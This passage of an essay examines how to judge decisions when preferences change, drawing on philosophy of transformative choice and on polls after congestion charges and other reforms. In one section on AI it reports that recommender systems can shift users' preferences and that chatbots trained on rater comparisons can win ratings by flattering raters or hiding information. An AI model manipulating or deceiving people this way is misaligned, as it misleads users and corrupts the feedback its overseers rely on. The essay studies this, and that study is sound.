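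Pettigrew also concedes that the result can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. "Becoming a parent" may rank above the alternative even when "becoming the parent of an introvert" and "becoming the parent of an extrovert", considered separately, do not. He responds that one level of description is the right one, but the person still has to find it.

### Comparing the selves and weighting them

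The scale for utility is arbitrary, as it is for temperature. A later self who rates childlessness 2 and parenthood 9 has the same preferences as one who rates them 4 and 18. But if we put the second pair of numbers into the table, the earlier self needs a weight of about 0.74 to prevail, rather than 0.58. An average therefore means little until we have found a common scale for the two selves.

*The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) explains how Pettigrew measures a self's utilities by the gambles it would accept. We give the best outcome 10 and the worst 0. If someone is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 7.5. These numbers represent how much one self values each outcome relative to the others. But a placid person and a passionate one might both have scales from 0 to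 10 and not care equally, so to compare two selves we need a further assumption, for example that the best outcome matters as much to one as to the other.

Randell objects that gambles also mismeasure some experiences within a single life. Mountaineers value a climb partly because it is dangerous, and a perfectly safe ascent would be a different and lesser experience for them. Randell thinks the same is true of some transformative choices. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as older colleagues, and may later take pride in having avoided this. The method assumes that a chance of something is worth having only for the sake of the thing itself, so it leaves out any value that comes from the risk. Pettigrew accepts that people's willingness to gamble does not always match how much they want something, but thinks it usually comes close enough. Randell replies that transformative choices are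 unusual in this respect.

Even with a common scale, someone has to choose the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that Pettigrew's theory of rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew does suggest some reasonable ways to choose them, such as giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one, so that people do not abandon their values whenever other values would be easier to satisfy.

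Burri tests this suggestion on Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, and giving more weight to his present self supports that. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue instead that Fernanda's retired self has morally better values and should therefore get more weight.

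Many people will agree with Burri about Fernanda. But someone who weights the selves by how good their values are must already know which values are better, and the verdicts of the two selves were supposed to help answer that. The average can still show a person who has some independent view of which values are better how far the decision depends on that view. The woman in the table, for example, may learn that parenthood wins only if she gives her present self almost no weight, even if she cannot settle on an exact figure.

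### Letting each self judge only its own life

Bykvist's method compares how strongly a person would favour each life while leading it, and needs neither a veto nor an average. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) applies it to the reluctant spouse, who will regret either choice. A later paper gives a pattern of numbers that fits this case, with positive numbers for a life the person favours and negative numbers for one they dislike.

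| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If the person marries | −2 | 0 |
| If the person stays single | 8 | 6 |

Neither life passes a test that requires the person to prefer it once they are living it. Averaging with equal weights doesn't decide between them, because both lives score 3. Bykvist would compare only the −2 that the married person gives to marriage with the 6 that the single person gives to being single. On this view, the person should stay single. They will think marriage would have been even better, but that preference doesn't count because they will never be in that marriage.

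Bykvist ignores the other two numbers mainly because preferences between lives can hide how people feel about the life they have. Suppose a person would rate both lives −20 if they chose the first, and both 20 if they chose the second. They would be indifferent between the two lives either way. But they would detest living the first and love living the second, so the second is obviously better for them.

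For the same reason, the selves can agree and still be a poor guide. With different numbers, someone living the first life might rate it 0 and the second −2, while someone living the second might rate the first 8 and the second 6. Whichever life they lead, they prefer the first. As an invented example, the first might be life in a strict monastery and the second an ordinary life. In the monastery, the person would feel indifferent to their life but still slightly prefer it to the ordinary one. They would be happy in the ordinary life, even though they would think the monastic life better. The two-sided test favors the monastery. Bykvist would advise the ordinary life, because the person would rate it 6 while living it and would rate monastic life only 0 while living that.

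Bykvist's rule is attractive when both selves are sensible and only the person's own well-being is at stake. Without restrictions, though, it would favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since that Bob rates his life at 100 per step and the original Bob rates his at only 10. Bykvist need not accept this, because the argument assumes that the attitudes it counts are rational, autonomous and authentic, and theories that also consider the worth of a life would compare only equally worthwhile lives. A conspiracy theorist produced by a recommender system probably does not meet the condition on attitudes. But then the judgement that the system manipulated Bob decides the case, and the rule compares numbers only for selves who have already met that condition.

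### Small steps that both selves approve

The two-sided test has another weakness when values change gradually. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses it at any price. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist in practice and could give the money to charity.

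The original Gandhi might decide to stop after five pills, but by then he is only 95% as reluctant to take the sixth as he was at the start. If each new Gandhi is willing to lose five more points, twenty rounds will take him from complete pacifism to none. Each round passes the two-sided test, because Gandhi accepts the pills beforehand and is glad of the money afterwards, but the original Gandhi would never have agreed to the whole series. Ullmann-Margalit's drifting, in which people make a big decision without noticing, can follow the same pattern.

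One repair is to check each proposed step against the values of the first self as well as those of the most recent one. Carroll and colleagues propose a veto that works similarly, since it takes into account the views of every self the person could reach, including the original Gandhi. Alexander suggests that Gandhi precommit by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if Gandhi takes more than five pills.

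But the earlier self may have been wrong. Suppose a boy grows up despising the people of a neighbouring country, then plays football with one of them at fifteen, shares a flat with two at twenty, and marries one at thirty. At ten he would have been disgusted by the man he became. A rule that gave the earlier self a permanent veto would stop Gandhi's decline, but it would also have stopped this man from losing his prejudice.

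The number of steps is less informative than what the person got out of each one. Gandhi took the pills for the money, which has no bearing on whether murder is wrong. The boy learned what his neighbours were like, which is relevant to whether he was right to despise them. Someone looking back over a long series of approved changes could ask at each step whether they had learned something relevant or had merely been paid, praised or worn down.

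### AI systems trained on changing preferences

Designers of AI systems have to choose among these rules, even if they don't realise it. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follows the rule of scoring as one goes, because each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots learn partly from people who compare their answers after reading them, which Carroll and colleagues liken to scoring by final values. A chatbot trained this way can get better ratings by helping its raters, but also by flattering them or hiding information from them.

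Regularly retraining a system on people's latest preferences does not remove the problem. If the system has already made Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new training data will show that he is satisfied with them. Each version of Bob approves the next step, as with Gandhi.

Carroll and colleagues find that each of their eight rules either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be very useful. They doubt that any rule will be right in every case, but they are not entirely pessimistic, since people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences change.

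Some apparent changes of value may also be noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same question between 6% and 20% of the time. The less stable a person's answers were, the worse simple AI models predicted them. A designer who always used the latest answer would treat every slip of attention as a change of mind, but averaging all the answers would dilute any real improvement in someone's moral views.

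Training can also shape the values of the AI system itself. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes that its Claude models will endorse the values it tries to give them, but it does not want their safety to depend on their accepting its reasoning, because training may not have produced the values it intended.

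## Reading a rise in public support after a policy takes effect

Politicians who force through an unpopular policy sometimes predict that voters will be grateful later, much as Stone predicted that psychiatric patients would be. Polls taken before and after the policy starts record what people thought at the time, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. But a poll combines many people's opinions, and those people may differ in why they support the policy. Some may have learned something, some may have simply got used to the policy, and others may just be more willing to say what they already thought. Over a longer period, the people answering will also change.

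### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city on weekdays. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how badly the policy started. The city's mayor had promised no tolls, but the small Green Party then demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. Once the charge began, traffic across the boundary fell by about 22% and congestion by 30% to 50%. After the trial ended, 53% voted in a referendum that September to keep the charge, which returned in 2007.

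Eliasson compared six surveys that asked residents how they would vote in such a referendum.

| Year of survey | State of the charge | Would vote yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| 2006 | Trial under way | 53% |
| 2007 | Permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

Leaving out undecided people, two thirds opposed the charge in 2005 and more than two thirds supported it in 2011. The change is a little smaller with undecided people included, as the share who would have voted yes rose from 30% to 57%. The surveys also covered slightly different areas, but Eliasson checked that this made little difference.

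People's beliefs about the charge's effects changed much less than their support did, which suggests that support didn't rise mainly because people saw the queues shrink and realised that the charge worked. If it had, they would have corrected a factual belief, like the person who opens Ammann's yellow box, and their approval would be good evidence. Beliefs about the effects became somewhat more favourable in 2006 but had fallen back to roughly their 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15% to 53%.

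Many people did not notice that they had changed their minds. Between the 2005 and 2006 surveys, the share of respondents who would vote yes rose by 19 percentage points. In 2006, 29% of respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13% of voters said they had become more positive. Eliasson concludes that more than half of the change in opinion went unnoticed, which is the kind of forgetting that psychologists have found in individuals. Respondents were just as unaware of changes in their driving, and the cuts they reported accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in private car trips.

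Eliasson thinks support may have grown for several reasons. The referendum made up for the broken promise. Politicians then set aside the revenue for a new motorway, which suggested to drivers that the charge was not an attack on them, and the debate moved from morality to practical details. People may also have opposed first the charge's introduction and then its removal because they favoured whatever arrangement was in place, a tendency called status quo bias. If this bias produced most of the new support, Stockholmers would probably have come to support a badly designed charge too.

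The referendum is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Voters chose to bring the charge back several weeks after it had stopped. Elster proposed that a preference based on learning will survive a return to the old circumstances, and support for the charge did. But after only a few weeks without the charge, people may still have thought of it as normal. Some of the further rise in support after the vote may have come from people's tendency to like what they have chosen.

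Eliasson ends by asking whether experts may advise politicians to defy voters on the grounds that the voters will approve afterwards. If opinions are this easy to shift, planners could treat that as permission to shift them towards their own preferences.

### Gothenburg's similar rise and later fall

Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. The city had less congestion than Stockholm and relied more on cars, and its politicians mainly wanted the money for a package of building projects. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) uses postal surveys from before and after the charge began to estimate how much each possible cause contributed to the rise in support. It attributes the rise mainly to status quo bias, and none of it to benefits being larger than people had expected. Maria Börjesson describes this bias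 in KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, saying that people oppose new things, "but once it's there, they accept it."

*Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2017) reports that support in these surveys rose from 33% to 50%, excluding undecided respondents. Answers to broader questions about taxes, equality and the environment hardly changed. Residents therefore seem to have changed their opinion of one policy but not their values, so their approval tells us little about whether anyone's values improved. The two surveys sampled different people, however, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds.

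Researchers who followed the same people over time attribute more of the change to experience. Schuitema, Jakobsson Bergstad and colleagues (2016), in *The road to acceptance*, surveyed a panel of 4,738 people twice before the charge began and once afterwards. The system was easier to use and had fewer bad effects than respondents had expected. But their change in attitude was most closely associated with abstract beliefs about whether the charge expressed their values. In another set of surveys, between June 2012 and May 2013, acceptance rose most among residents who thought the charge had turned out fairer than expected or had improved the environment. It fell among those who were disappointed on these points.

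If people changed their minds because they experienced the charge as fair and effective, their approval is some evidence of its merits. But approval could also come first, because someone who has accepted a charge may start to see it as fair. Eliasson cites earlier research in which people who expected to lose from a charge rated it as less fair and less effective. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons Learned from the Implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) reports that attitudes improved both among people who changed how they travelled and among those who kept driving and paid, so no single way of adapting can fully explain the change.

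Comparing the two cities provides a better test. In the first year or so, support rose by 19 points in Stockholm and 17 in Gothenburg, but the charges affected residents very differently. According to *Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (2018), both charges did more good than harm by the usual economic accounting, but Stockholm's drivers saved far more time. In Gothenburg, most residents lost out, and the charge took a larger share of income from poorer car owners. Much of the revenue went towards a rail tunnel, the West Link, whose expected benefits were worth less than half its cost. Support still rose about as much there at first as in Stockholm, so an early rise is poor evidence that a charge is good for the people who pay it.

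Opinion in the two cities diverged over time. In Gothenburg, 55% voted to abolish the charge in an advisory referendum in September 2014, but the city kept it because the building projects depended on the money. A poll that autumn found 51% in favour of the charge. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, suggest that undecided people may have leaned against the charge, or that its supporters were readier to answer pollsters. Support fell after the city raised the charge in 2015, and it kept falling. In the University of Gothenburg's yearly surveys, summarised in SOM-institutet's *Göteborgstrender 2016-2025* (2026), the share of residents calling the charge a good proposal was 32% at both the start and the end of the series.

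Support in Stockholm also fell, from over 70% in 2013 to 60% in 2016, after the city raised the peak charge by 75% and extended the system to a bypass. Status quo bias could explain a drop after any increase, since people aren't used to the higher charge. But we would then expect support to recover as drivers got used to it, and Gothenburg shows little sign of a recovery.

Governments end some charges before people can get used to them. Hess and Börjesson mention that Lyon introduced a toll in 1997 and soon abolished it because the public disliked it. Since governments tend to drop policies that stay unpopular, people who study only the surviving ones will find more approval than if they studied them all. Van Wee, Annema and van Barneveld (2023), in *Controversial policies*, found that support had risen in every published before-and-after study of road pricing they could locate, though they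 acknowledge that it may have fallen elsewhere. Several of those studies took their second measurement within about a year, which would have been too early to detect Gothenburg's decline.

Suppose support rises in the first year after 85% of good policies and 70% of bad ones. If good and bad policies are equally common, a first-year rise increases the chance that a policy is good from 50% to only 55%. Now suppose that 60% of the good policies and 25% of the bad ones are still popular ten years later. Popularity at that point would increase the chance from 50% to 71%.

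### New York's first six months

In January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. Most pay $9 a day (Mass Transit's *NY*, 2025). Siena College, which regularly polls voters in the state, asked about the toll before and after it started. Newsmax's *Poll* (2025) gives the December and March figures, Streetsblog New York City's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) gives the May figures, and Siena College (2025) gives the June figures.

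| Siena poll | New York City, for and against | Whole state, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, before the toll | 32% and 56% | 29% and 51% |
| March 2025 | 42% and 35% | 33% and 40% |
| May 2025 | not given | 39% and 41% |
| June 2025 | more for than against | 37% and 44% |

City voters went from opposing the toll by 24 points to favouring it by 7, a swing of 31. The whole state swung by only 15 points over the same months. The city has roughly four in ten of the state's voters, so its swing would account for about 12 of those 15 points. Opinion among voters elsewhere, most of whom seldom drive into Manhattan, can hardly have changed. That fits the idea that people have to live with a toll before they come to support it, whether they learn from the experience or merely get used to it.

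Politics may also have contributed. By March President Trump was trying to end the toll, and according to Streetsblog New York City's *Siena Poll* (2025), the new question asked whether it should stay or Trump should end it. A city voter who disliked the toll, but disliked Trump more, might have wanted to keep it. Another pollster, Morning Consult, found much higher support early in 2025. According to TollRoadsNews' *Poll Shows Most New Yorkers Now Support Congestion Pricing*, 59% of 1,200 registered voters wanted Trump to let the toll continue. That figure doesn't belong in the same series as Siena's, since a different pollster asked a different question. We also can't tell from six months of polls whether New York's opinion will develop like Stockholm's or Gothenburg's.

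### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that increasing some quantity, such as a tax or a speed limit, would be bad. We ask whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they believe the present level is the best available, or close to it. Few quantities are at their best level by chance, so the person needs to explain why this one is. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they prefer the present level only because it is the present level.

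In 2005 driving into central Stockholm was free, and most residents opposed a charge. Presumably few of them would have wanted the city to pay people to drive in at rush hour either. Under the test, residents who opposed both would have to explain why zero was the right price. By 2011 the peak charge was about €2, and residents who wanted neither to abolish it nor to raise it would have to explain why €2 was right.

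An opponent in 2005 could have answered that zero was special because a free road needs no cameras or invoices. The system cost about €200 million to introduce, including its first year of operation. Bostrom and Ord accept answers of this kind. Someone who defended the €2 charge in 2011 might have struggled more to explain why it shouldn't be higher. *Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* describes modelling in which the charges were probably close to the best level after the 2016 increase, which raised Stockholm's peak charge to €3.50. Their test can reveal that someone has no reason for preferring a particular price, but it can't determine which price is right.

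The cost of switching can even justify opposing a policy beforehand and supporting it afterwards. Suppose a resident valued the improvement in traffic at €30 million a year and judged the policy over ten years. Introducing and running the system for that time would cost nearly €400 million, including about €22 million for each year after the first, and the benefits would be only €300 million, so she should vote no. Once the city had paid for the system, each further year would cost about €22 million and bring €30 million in benefits, so she should vote to keep it. Her vote would change without any bias or new opinion of the charge, and her later support would not show that introducing it had been right.

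Van Wee and colleagues describe a similar test on a smaller scale. A Dutch council wanted to make a road one-way for cars, and many residents protested about the detour. The researchers asked some of them whether they would campaign for two-way traffic if the road had been one-way for decades. Several didn't know, mainly because two-way traffic would bring more noise, pollution and danger. They had apparently thought less about these drawbacks while they were used to two-way traffic.

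### Smoking bans and same-sex marriage

A ban on smoking in pubs takes something away from smokers, so their approval is more surprising than that of other customers. Ireland banned smoking in almost all workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) interviewed Irish smokers shortly before the ban took effect and again eight or nine months later. Support for a complete ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, and in restaurants from 45% to 77%. Asked about the law as a whole, 83% of the smokers called it good or very good.

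The period was too short for a new generation to account for the change, so these smokers must have changed their minds, or at least their answers. Status quo bias could still explain some of the change. Other evidence supports the ban more strongly. Patrick Goodman and colleagues (2007) measured the air in a sample of Dublin pubs before and after the ban and found that fine-particle pollution fell by 83%. Someone who disliked the law could accept that bar staff were breathing cleaner air, but would then have to explain why smokers' convenience mattered more.

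Opinion on same-sex marriage changed over a much longer period. Gallup found that 27% of Americans favoured legal recognition in 1996 and 68% did in 2025. Over three decades many older people die and younger ones reach voting age, so support can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of an older generation and 70% of a younger one support a reform, and everyone keeps the same view for life. When the older generation makes up 70% of adults, total support is 35%. When its share falls to 20%, total support rises to 60%.

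Opposition to same-sex marriage in the United States fell from 71% in 1988 to 52% in 2006. The sociologist Dawn Baunach (2011) compared the views that people born in the same years held at different dates, and attributed about two thirds of the fall to people changing their minds and one third to younger generations replacing older ones.

The reasons people gave for changing their minds are useful because a critic can assess them. In a 2013 Pew survey, 28% of supporters of same-sex marriage said they had once held a different view. The most common reason, given by about a third of those who had changed their minds, was that they knew someone who was gay. Someone who had believed that gay couples were incapable of lasting love would have learned something relevant from a cousin's thirty-year relationship, but someone who objected on scriptural grounds might not have.

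Law can also change what people believe about each other. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed Americans repeatedly before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans supported same-sex marriage more than before, but their own attitudes did not change. Supporters of a reform who wrongly thought they were alone may speak up once they learn that others agree, and opponents who come to feel outnumbered may fall silent. A pollster might then record more approval even though nobody had changed their mind.

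Opinion does not always follow the law. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) analysed about a million responses to tests and questions about attitudes to gay people. Bias was already declining, and it declined faster in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves. In states where it became legal only through the Supreme Court's ruling, bias increased afterwards. The states were not chosen at random, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But in the second group, having the law in place was not enough to make people approve of it, at least at first.

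### Approval by people who never knew anything else

After about a century, nobody remembers the debate over a reform, and nearly everyone has grown up with its result. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams warns against relying on a society's satisfaction with its own morals. The Romans were proud of having ended human sacrifice. The Senate banned it in 97 BC, less than twenty years after Romans had buried two Greeks and two Gauls alive in the cattle market. Pliny the Elder later wrote that the world owed Rome an incalculable debt for suppressing such rites. Yet Rome in Pliny's time still held vast numbers of slaves, and crowds watched prisoners die in the arena for entertainment.

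The Romans were probably right to end human sacrifice, but they were wrong to think that correcting one great wrong made them unlikely to be committing others. Williams argues that almost every past society has done serious wrong without realising it, and that ours is unlikely to be an exception. He adds that a society can go wrong in many separate ways, such as being mistaken about who counts morally or about what we owe them. If a society faced fifteen independent moral questions and had a 95% chance of being right about each, it would have only a 46% chance of being right about all of them. Williams therefore wants societies to work to find their own errors and to stay flexible enough to correct them quickly.

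Approval by a later generation is weaker evidence than the approval of Stockholm's drivers. The drivers had at least lived both with and without the congestion charge, while people born after a reform have lived only with its result and learned to judge it from people who already accepted it. They never held the old values themselves, and the people who did are no longer alive to judge the change.

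We can do part of that job using their records. Old speeches and letters contain predictions as well as values, and we can check the predictions. Many opponents of votes for women said that politics would lead wives to neglect their homes and set husbands and wives against each other. If women had voted for decades without this happening, even someone who shared those opponents' ideal of family life would have lost a reason to oppose the vote. Records also keep us from imagining that the earlier public secretly agreed with us, as Anna might have imagined about her younger self.

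People who dissented at the time are especially useful, because their standards cannot have come from later generations. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and sent it to their fellow Quakers, whose meetings passed it to higher meetings and then set it aside. The settlers appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. Slave-owning Quakers also accepted that rule, so a modern reader can condemn them by a principle they professed themselves.

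We tend to remember the dissenters whose views we now share. Many eugenicists in the early twentieth century also believed they were ahead of their time, and anyone who searches the archives for forerunners of a modern opinion will probably find some. It helps to look at how the majority responded to dissent. From 1836 to 1844, the United States House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery. Its members may have wanted to avoid a quarrel that could split the country, but when a majority refuses to hear an objection, later readers have little reason to think it had a good answer.

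Rome is harder to check in this way. Seneca urged masters to dine with their slaves and remember that they were human, but he did not call for an end to slavery. Enslaved people left very little writing about what they thought of slavery. The surviving books come mostly from people who owned slaves or lived comfortably among those who did, so they probably make Roman society look more content with slavery than it was.
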